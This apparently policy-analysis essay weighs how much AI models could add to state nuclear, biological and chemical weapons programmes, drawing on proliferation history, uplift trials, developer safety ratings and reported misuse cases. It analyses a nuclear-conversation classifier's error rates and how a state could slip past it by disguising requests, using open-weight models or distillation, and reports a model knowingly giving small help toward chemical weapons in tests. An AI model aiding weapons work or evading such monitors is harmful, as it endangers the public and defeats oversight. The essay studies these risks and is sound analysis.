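Some of the argument is well supported. Leading models can do expert work in mathematics and several sciences, companies improve them for commercial reasons, and anyone can download models nearly as good. A government with a nuclear industry could also use such a model for ordinary engineering, such as writing control software or analysing data.

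It is harder to know whether models have the specific knowledge that a weapons programme needs. Much of that knowledge is secret, so it should be largely missing from their training data. The results of tests that might settle the question are often secret too. A model might use basic physics to work out some of what is missing, but a government without weapons experts would have trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that even the best models need human review on complex, high-stakes tasks.

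The claim about tacit knowledge is mostly extrapolation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws on the work of the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and a model might reconstruct it. Some is physical skill, such as a machinist's feel for a tool, and some exists only in a group that has learned to work together. A model can coach people in these skills, but they still have to practise.

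Even if AI did replace scarce experts, the time saved would depend on what was slowing the programme down. A hypothetical ten-year programme might spend three years on research and design, then seven on building and running plants. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the programme would still take 7.3 years. AI could save more if much of the time at the plants went on faults that inexperienced engineers could not diagnose. If better advice also saved two of those seven years, the total would fall to 5.3. Allison and Herzog accept that physics and the rate at which plants can produce material set limits that no design aid can remove.

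Past cases suggest that information alone does almost nothing for a government unless it already has strong industry and good scientists, and that even then it only saves some time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project, and Bostrom cites research suggesting that it would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb without the spies. Libya, which lacked the industry and scientists, received a warhead design from Khan's network and never came close to using it.

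Supporters of the AI argument can reply that engineers can ask a model why a machine keeps failing and what to try next, which makes it more like a foreign adviser than a stolen blueprint. If so, AI could help badly run programmes much more than blueprints did. The best test would be a government whose centrifuges work poorly and whose engineers can consult a good model, but outsiders might not learn the result for years.

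## The view that material, industry and organisation limit what AI can add

Several governments have had foreign help with nuclear weapons and used it poorly, and people who doubt that AI will spread the bomb start from this record. Montgomery (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that new technologies neither help nor hinder proliferation by themselves, and that their net effect is likely to be small. Specialists have not settled the matter. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced a discussion of it in March, the first question listed was whether evolving technologies would make it easier for states to build the bomb.

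### What Khan's customers gained

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users get access to it (diffusion), put it into regular use (adoption), and change their existing systems to accommodate it (integration). Other governments then try to contain or reverse the effects (stabilization). Much of the worry about AI concerns diffusion, because anyone can download a good model. Montgomery pays more attention to adoption and integration, where a programme can fail even after acquiring the technology. A design may require precision engineers or an aluminium industry that the new user lacks. Mistakes with complicated machines are easy to make and hard to diagnose, and a programme organised around one way of producing fissile material cannot easily switch to another.

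Montgomery's main case is A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which he chose because outside help should have worked best there. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to use the stolen plans, which were incomplete and for a design Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that the resulting machine took six years to develop, while countries that designed their own simple centrifuges took two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same troublesome design. Khan's customers also bought the same parts, which made them easier to catch. In 2003, the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, after intelligence agencies had tracked the cargo from the factory.

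Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation and counts it as a success for those trying to prevent it, but the evidence does not fully support this. Countries that can design their own centrifuges tend to have better engineers, and he acknowledges that the governments that seek help are often those least able to use it, so their programmes might have been slow anyway. Slow programmes also did not always fail. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed little to Khan, but the country probably began making centrifuge parts at home by 2009, and enriched uranium has since added to its arsenal. Iran started with Khan's designs and later enriched uranium close to weapons grade.

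Montgomery also expects governments to react to new dangers, as they did by tightening export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and again after exposing Khan. Such controls should still work for centrifuge parts, but an engineer can download an AI model without a shipment that governments could intercept.

He says little about AI as an aid to building weapons. He mentions that it might speed up the prototyping of centrifuge components, but mostly discusses it as a way to find secret programmes. His conclusion about AI is therefore an inference from older technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is already in wide use. Their reply is strongest on diffusion and also helps with adoption, but they don't explain how a badly organised programme would integrate what it learned.

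### The alarm over 3D printing

3D printing caused similar alarm about a decade ago. A 2015 headline about home-made guns on a Washington Post blog included the words "Next it will be nuclear weapons. Really." National Defense University's WMD Center, an American military research group, argued that digital technologies in general were fundamentally changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, partly by making the means to produce them available to more people.

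Montgomery reports no evidence so far that 3D printing has raised the risk of proliferation. Large components are hard to print, much of the work before and after printing is still manual, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about machined ones. He thinks countries with advanced weapons programmes have more to gain from printing than newcomers. In 2018 the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, brought together technical experts, industry representatives and export-control officials. They judged the risk at the time to be low.

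One reason given was that there was little data on whether any country was using 3D printers in its nuclear work. This is weak reassurance, since a secret programme would not publish such data. A better reason is that a printer can make the shape in a digital file, but its owner still has to know which shape is needed and why the part later breaks. AI might supply some of that understanding, so the failure of the earlier prediction about printers is only limited evidence against the new one about AI.

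### Access to material

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the disarmament centre VCDNP held workshops for AI and nuclear security specialists. The Forum concluded that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that dangerous knowledge matters less. It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

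The workshops covered only the security of civilian sites. The Forum left out weapons development because assessing it would take classified information. The Forum's conclusion applies to terrorist groups, which would have to steal their material.

A government can make its own fissile material, but doing so requires knowledge, so the distinction between material and knowledge is less clear. An AI model that helps engineers work out why their centrifuges keep breaking brings the government closer to having material. The finding still applies to governments when it comes to bomb design, because design advice achieves little without material to put in the bomb.

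The Forum's work applies more directly to custody in a collapsing country. The specialists worried that AI could help attackers piece together public information about a site or deceive its staff. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of guards, barriers and alarms, and on secrecy about their security arrangements. A government that has stopped paying its guards may lose several of those layers at once, and AI could make it easier for outsiders to exploit the gaps.

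### Whether chatbots have nuclear expertise

In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear warheads, to assess whether its models could help with proliferation. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says the partnership is needed because the same physics applies to reactors and weapons, and because the relevant information is too sensitive for a company to judge the danger alone.

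Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told WIRED in October 2025 that this work rested on the scientifically unsupported assumption that a chatbot will develop nuclear capabilities without training on the relevant data. She argued that if the models have never seen secret information, a test that finds nothing dangerous hasn't been shown to be thorough. Khlaaf and West (2025) object more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, calling many claims about AI's military value unsubstantiated. They also reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon.

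Khlaaf does think AI could spread nuclear knowledge if companies train their models on sensitive nuclear data. In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), she and the nuclear safety specialist Sofia Guerra warn that a model would retain some of that data and that attackers might then extract it. They particularly worry about plans to use language models in licensing reactors, and about OpenAI's partnership with the American national laboratories. On this account, a weak nuclear programme would gain most by stealing or breaking into a model that someone else had trained on good data, because a model trained on the programme's own records would mainly reproduce what its engineers already knew, including their mistakes.

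Khlaaf's point about data is strong where the answer depends on unpublished measurements, such as how a material behaves under extreme conditions, but weaker where a model can reason its way to an answer. The AI Now Institute also relies on accuracy tests of models such as GPT-4o, which are too old to be a good guide to current models. A more durable objection is that people tend to trust a machine's answer, so even nuclear experts may miss a subtle error in convincing text.

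### A bomb on paper

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California tested how far public information could take someone towards a nuclear weapon. Its Nth Country Experiment asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified sources, as if they worked for a small country that wanted a few bombs to increase its influence abroad. David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work, and by 1967 they had a detailed design. Laboratory experts judged that it would probably have worked.

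The experiment suggests that design knowledge was already a fairly low barrier for people with the right education sixty years ago. This weakens Allison and Herzog's argument that AI matters because it could replace scarce weapon designers, since a country with good physicists could probably have designed a weapon without AI.

But Dobson and Selden only had to produce a paper design. They didn't have to make fissile material, build the device or fit it to a missile. When they needed an experiment, they could describe it and Livermore's specialists would work out the result. A real programme would have to do the experiment, and might get it wrong or attract attention. The physicists also worked in a well-run laboratory, without the threat of prison if they fell behind.

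In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined what a design on paper leaves out. They interviewed American weapon designers, who said that computer programs could only approximate a nuclear explosion and that designers needed judgement to know when to trust the results. New designers developed this judgement over years of working with experienced ones and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that, if all the designers retired without training successors, the world might partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Someone could reinvent them, but would have to relearn many things that nobody had written down.

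MacKenzie and Spinardi cited Britain's experience as evidence that know-how limits how quickly a state can build a bomb. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and did not test it until October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the first American bombs. But Britain also had to build reactors to make plutonium, so the delay wasn't all due to missing know-how. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also working on advanced weapons, which demand finer judgement than a first crude bomb.

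Together, the two studies suggest that AI would help least with the basic idea of a bomb, which physicists can already work out, and could help more with the practical judgement needed later. However, models have the least training data on that judgement.

### Why Iraq and Libya failed

Material and know-how don't fully explain why rich governments with foreign suppliers have failed to build nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, looked to management for an explanation. He counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that started after 1970, only three had a bomb by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average, although the technology was older and better understood by then.

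In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that more of the later programmes were under rulers who governed through personal favour and fear. Scientists do their best work when they can set their own technical priorities and admit mistakes to one another. A ruler who changes the plan on a whim, promotes favourites and punishes failure makes this impossible. Mao's China was a partial exception, because Marshal Nie Rongzhen protected the weapons scientists from much of the political pressure on everyone else.

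Iraq shows the damage such a ruler can do. In December 1979 Saddam Hussein's police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, one of the country's leading nuclear scientists, who spent more than ten years in prison. When his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar spoke up for him, the regime detained Jafar too, for about 20 months, then put him in charge of the secret uranium enrichment effort. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel later took control of much of the programme and pressed for quick results. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a rush to build one bomb within months from reactor fuel under international safeguards. Iraq had not built the bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and its own enrichment effort had produced far too little material for a weapon in about a decade of work.

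Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer places less weight on meddling. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), which draws on documents and interviews from Iraq and Libya, she argues that Saddam and Qaddafi often had too little control over their programmes, because they had weakened the institutions that might have planned and supervised the work. Iraq had capable scientists and a functioning bureaucracy, and she thinks it almost succeeded. Libya, where Qaddafi had dismantled much of the ordinary state in the 1970s, never came close. Its programme depended on buying equipment abroad that it lacked the staff to use.

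These explanations have different implications for AI. If a ruler ruins a programme by overruling good advice, more good advice from an AI model won't help much. But if he can't tell what his programme is doing, a model that could analyse its records might be valuable to him.

Hymans' longer times may have causes besides poor management. Later programmes also faced stricter export controls and treaty obligations, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Some personal dictatorships have also succeeded. Stalin's scientists tested a bomb in 1949, four years after he made the project a top priority, and North Korea has carried out six tests. Both regimes protected their weapons scientists and gave them priority over almost everything else, which a ruler can do even if he governs the rest of the country badly.

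### Kemp's case that centrifuges are within reach

Kemp's estimate about Khan's centrifuge supports Montgomery's argument, but Kemp's own argument runs counter to it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that many states, including developing ones, could build basic centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, export controls protect less than governments suppose, and preventing proliferation depends mainly on whether states want the bomb.

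If many countries can already build centrifuges, AI gives them little that they lack, which supports the sceptics' case. But it also means that scarce material offers less protection, because a competent government can make its own. Kemp's evidence comes from countries that tried to build centrifuges, and some of them made only a few working machines. Running thousands together for years is a larger task that depends more on steady management.

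If centrifuges are technically within reach, poor organisation may be one of the main things slowing the most erratic governments, including the personalist rulers who may be likelier to misuse a bomb. Invented numbers can illustrate how a lower chance of getting a bomb might offset a higher chance of misusing it. Suppose a well-run government that seeks a bomb has an 80 percent chance of getting one and then a 3 percent chance of misusing it within ten years. Its attempt has a 2.4 percent chance of leading to misuse. A personalist ruler might be three times as likely to misuse a bomb, at 9 percent, but have only a 20 percent chance of getting one, which makes the overall chance 1.8 percent. If AI doubled his chance of getting a bomb, the overall chance would rise to 3.6 percent, higher than the well-run government's.

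If personalist rulers start more programmes, as Way and Weeks' findings suggest, the difference would be larger. Delay also matters because other events can end a slow programme. War stopped Iraq's in 1991, and Qaddafi gave up Libya's in 2003. AI could be dangerous without transforming a programme like Iraq's. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq almost succeeded, saving it two or three years might have been enough for it to build a weapon.

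### An AI adviser in a badly run programme

AI might make up for bad managers, or they might ignore it as they ignored their own scientists. A ruler cannot intimidate it with threats of prison or harm to family, which gives it a clear advantage over a frightened engineer. Junior staff could ask it questions that would be risky to ask their boss. A ruler who suspected his officials of hiding delays could use it to compare their reports with purchase orders and production figures.

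An AI model's answers would only be as good as the information people gave it. Officials who expect punishment for bad results may falsify the figures before anyone gives them to the model. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a ruler who wants to hear that the bomb will be ready by spring may get that answer.

An AI model's advice helps a weapons programme only if managers act on it. Suppose a model finds the right solution to 90 percent of a programme's serious problems, but the managers accept its solutions only 20 percent of the time. The programme then solves 18 percent of those problems with the model's help. A perfect model would raise that to 20 percent, while accepting half of the imperfect model's solutions would raise it to 45 percent. On these invented numbers, better management would help far more than a better model.

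AI could also reduce the management problem. If it let a few loyal engineers do a large team's design work, as Allison and Herzog expect, that might appeal to a ruler who fears giving power to a large scientific establishment. AI would help him less in running an enrichment plant, where hundreds of people have to maintain machines, order parts and report faults truthfully for years.

Iraq in the 1980s would probably have gained more from an AI adviser than Libya, because it had scientists who could use the advice and an organisation that sometimes worked. The governments of most concern may therefore be those that are badly run but still partly functional, and whose rulers are willing to let their engineers work without interference.

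## What tests and known cases show AI adding to weapons programmes

AI advice helps a weapons programme only if it includes something the programme's own staff don't know. Developers and governments have been testing for this since about 2023, and they have published far more about biology than about nuclear weapons. AI companies have also caught a few people using their models for weapons research. In North Korea's case, the clearest evidence is that its hackers and remote workers use AI to earn foreign currency.

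### A survey of specialists

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, asked specialists how AI might affect each stage of building nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering such weapons, funded the year-long study, which combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Between 17 and 53 people answered most of the core questions, depending on the weapon. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up experts' work and helps non-experts much less.

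For nuclear weapons, the respondents expected AI to help modestly with simulation, manufacturing and faults in enrichment plants. Bajema and Zarka think a country starting its first programme could gain more than an established nuclear power, which has already refined its designs. In biology they expect the largest gains in early research, especially for trained scientists who have never worked on weapons. Traditional chemical weapons already work, so a government has little reason to look for new ones. For all three kinds of weapon, the respondents thought the most immediate danger was AI helping attackers plan operations and spread false information, such as rumours that hamper doctors during an outbreak.

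Bajema and Zarka also object that much of the debate confuses what people could do with what they want to do. They see state interest in biological weapons moving from battlefield use towards covert or deniable attacks, and suggest that an authoritarian government may prefer to use AI for repression at home. If they are right, AI might increase the number of small attacks more than the chance of a very large one.

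The survey records opinions, mostly from the United States and allied countries, about models that are now more than a year old. Its conclusions also depend heavily on gaps in the models' training data, the limit that Khlaaf stresses, but newer models can sometimes make up for such gaps by reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics. Bajema and Zarka did expect AI's role to grow if models mastered the underlying science or began to control capable robots.

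### Nuclear weapons: secret tests and a published alarm

In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Anthropic's models. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and worked in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

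The public knows that the tests took place and which models were tested first, but not the questions, the answers or how the specialists graded them. These details are secret for good reason, since a list of the model's correct answers would be useful to a weapons programme. But the secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a serious problem or almost nothing. Anthropic and the NNSA later built a classifier that flags concerning conversations about nuclear technology, but this would be a sensible precaution whatever the tests found.

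The alarm is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as an email filter sorts out junk. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, tested it on invented prompts and sent the results to the NNSA to check. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

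Those percentages imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. The classifier got all the harmless prompts right, so if *p* is the concerning share, overall accuracy is 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 0.962 when *p* is about 0.73. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the number was close to 300, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were harmless.

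A classifier that flagged none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent, because a classifier with a 4 percent rate would pass such a test about one time in 26. That rate would matter much more in real use than in the test, because real misuse is rare, while three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. The next table is based on two invented numbers, a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects and 100 attempts at misuse among them.

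| True false-alarm rate | Real attempts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95 | about 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At the highest false-alarm rate, investigators would have to read more than 400 conversations to find one that mattered. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need to run the classifier on about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Real use could supply that many, and Anthropic has run the classifier on a share of its traffic, but it has not published a false-alarm rate. It does report that the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and that a second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not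 know it was running.

Missed conversations are a bigger problem when the user is a government. The classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 concerning prompts, even though none were written to avoid detection. A government's engineers could present their work as reactor maintenance or materials research, which the classifier has to let through. They could also run an open-weight model, which no company monitors. The classifier is therefore more likely to catch a careless individual than a state programme.

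The newest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, add little about nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons and no nuclear section. OpenAI stopped formally rating nuclear risk in 2025 and made it a subject for further research. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model the company's highest rating for cyberattacks and does not mention nuclear weapons.

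Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, still covers nuclear risk, through a capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats all four as one area of risk, so a single rating for that area would not show how much a model could help with nuclear work. At least one developer has run tests on all four, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

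Companies may have given no nuclear rating because they judge that the scarcity of nuclear material protects against the amateurs they worry about most, or because the results are secret. Either way, the lack of a rating does not show that the risk is low, and we can infer little from it about a government that already has centrifuges.

### Why biology is different

Unlike a nuclear programme, a biological weapons programme needs no fissile material, so more of what it lacks is specialised knowledge, which AI can supply. Most governments already have public health laboratories and staff who can handle dangerous microbes. Making and delivering the agent is still difficult, because living organisms often behave unpredictably.

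Contagion could also cause far more deaths than the attacker's own stock could alone. If an attack infects 100 people and each infected person passes the disease to 0.9 others on average, it dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each passes it to 1.5 others and nothing slows it down, the twentieth round of infection alone has more than 300,000 cases. Real epidemics slow as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused almost 15 million deaths in its first two years. Only a nuclear war involving many weapons would be likely to kill more.

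A government has a strong reason to avoid a contagious weapon, because the disease could spread back to its own people. This is close to Waltz's argument about retaliation, except that no enemy has to do anything. The reason may be weaker for a ruler who thinks he has a vaccine or cares little about his population. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox for military use, so fear of contagion does not always stop a state from developing such a weapon.

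### Trials of people with and without AI

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare the results. OpenAI ran such a trial in early 2024 and Anthropic ran another in 2025. In February 2026, researchers from Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and other organisations published a larger trial, and the research group Active Site published results from a laboratory trial.

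| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written questions about biological threats | With AI, scores rose by 0.9 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.3 for students, which could be chance |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | A written plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 25% average score without AI, 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
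| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% completed the core tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |

In written tests, the advantage AI gives people has grown from almost nothing to a large one. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices often did worse than the models did alone, which suggests they did not always know how to use the models' answers.

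Active Site's trial is the most important of these for judging real weapons work, because participants carried out procedures by hand. Its main result shows no benefit from AI, but only about four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial would usually have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in two months, but it cannot settle whether today's models would.

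### What the current ratings mean

Anthropic uses two thresholds in its September card. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use known, potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as reaching CB-1, though it admits that this is hard to be certain of, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. The company changed its threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so older ratings may not be comparable.

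OpenAI's closest equivalent to CB-1 is a rating of High. The company first gave it to a model in 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. It gave the same biological and chemical rating to two models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Companies use these ratings to decide which safeguards to switch on, and a cautious company will switch them on before it has proof. The ratings don't measure how much more likely an attack has become.

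The tests behind Anthropic's CB-2 decision are more relevant to governments because the participants were experts. The company asked biologists and chemists to develop attack scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards, then score its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the score for insights that only a few people in the world could provide.

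In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. All five used the model, so this was not a controlled trial. The specialist teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. A government that has ordinary biologists but few weapons specialists might hope for a similar result.

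Mythos 5.2, released in November, went somewhat further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that teams using the model wrote in 16 hours what would have taken them 15 working days without it. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report on that task scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of test will detect when a model does reach that threshold. MCNAIR, in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, asks for larger trials with people and for independent assessments, which would help because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome.

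Mythos 5.1's mistakes may matter as much as its scores. Experts who tested it found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Its answers also dismissed practical obstacles until the experts challenged them. People who knew the subject caught these errors, but others carried them forward. This supports Bajema and Zarka's view that experts gain more from AI than novices do. It also suggests that personalist regimes, where staff fear to object, would gain less than well-run laboratories.

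There is less evidence on chemical weapons, and much of it concerns whether a model will help rather than how useful its help would be. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some of Anthropic's tests in which the models operated a computer. For governments, older cases are more telling. North Korea, like Iraq and Syria, seems not to have needed AI for its chemical weapons. In 2017, agents whom the United States and others linked to North Korea killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. AI might help such states design an unfamiliar chemical agent or avoid controls on ingredients.

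### State biological programmes

The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes. In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the department said Russia's programme violates the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It also judged that North Korea could produce enough biological agents for military use if its leaders ordered it. The department was less definite about China and Iran. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic thinks access to the full abilities of a leading model could speed up such work.

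Russia denies the accusation, and North Korea denies having biological weapons. Washington has published little of the evidence behind its charges, and its record on such charges is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. But in 2003 the United States went to war partly over Iraqi biological weapons that did not exist. The charge against Russia is more credible because Russia inherited Soviet military laboratories that it has never opened to foreign inspectors. Much less is known about North Korea.

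Trials on novices are a poor guide to how much AI would help state laboratories. Active Site's participants struggled with basic techniques that a state's technicians use every day, so a state might benefit even though that trial found no clear benefit. On written tasks, where novices made large gains, a state might gain less because its scientists may already know what the novices learned from the model. A state could also adapt a model to its own unpublished data, which Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought would bring the greatest benefit.

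The closest evidence is therefore the exercise in which general biologists did nearly as well as specialists, although the teams only wrote a plan. It suggests that AI could help a government whose scientists are competent but lack a particular speciality. This may fit North Korea better than Russia. A more informative trial would follow trained laboratory teams for months on a harmless project of similar difficulty, some with AI and some without, but none of the four trials above did this.

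### Misuse that AI companies have caught

In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse it had stopped since the previous December. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes its statement that some scientists had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". WDBO, an American radio station, reported that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. The summary in Ground News' *Anthropic Blocks Scientists Tied to States in AI-Assisted Pathogen Research* counts five biological cases, including work intended for a military research institute. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, so nobody outside the company can check whether they were working on weapons, defences or ordinary science.

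The company also found people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, including missiles and armed drones. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen that evidently involved the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia. Of these, the missile work is the most relevant to nuclear weapons.

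Another case suggests that AI could help a weapons programme steal knowledge it cannot develop itself. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to run much of a campaign against Ukrainian and European targets, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They broke into drone manufacturers, took the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Nuclear secrets are much better protected than a drone company's files, but Bajema and Zarka warn that these secrets will become easier to steal as weapons laboratories digitise more of their work and connect it to AI systems.

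Anthropic sorted its cases into seven kinds of harm, and nuclear weapons were not among them. Perhaps nobody tried to use its models for nuclear weapons work, or perhaps a government with a secret bomb programme would avoid an American company's service. Anthropic says the cases it published are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. They show that some people with links to governments are willing to use a commercial model for weapons work, but not how many do so, or how much more it helped them than other tools would have.

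### Screening DNA orders and restricting models

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order contains DNA from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the White House ordered a rewrite of the policy.

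Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would pass such checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten target organisms. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell.

Screening DNA orders is useful against a lone attacker, who probably has to buy from a commercial supplier. It does much less against a government, which can make DNA in its own laboratories, order a domestic company to supply it, or use organisms it already has in storage. Screening would be more of a nuisance to a poor or isolated government that needs foreign suppliers, although it could order through a university or hospital to conceal its role.

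Restrictions on AI models have a similar weakness. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look like ordinary research, but this also stopped a great deal of legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 percent while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The nuclear classifier had the same problem, since most people who ask about dangerous subjects mean no harm. Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can apply to use Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

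A military laboratory would probably fail those checks, but a state university might pass even if some of its staff also worked for the military. Besides using an open-weight model, a government could train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation involving its most capable models, but no case of anyone misusing them for weapons work.

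### North Korea's stolen money

North Korea steals more cryptocurrency than any other government is known to. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, estimated that North Korea stole about $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated the thefts in 2025 alone at about $2 billion. These are large sums for a country whose economy produces roughly $30 billion a year.

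The country also sends thousands of computer specialists to work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. A United Nations panel that monitored sanctions estimated that these workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year. Most of their pay goes to the state, and some have also stolen data or money from their employers.

AI's contribution is clearest in the remote work. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do the jobs they got. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work, so AI lets it use many more people. Google and Microsoft have also reported North Koreans using AI to write job applications or alter photographs for identity documents.

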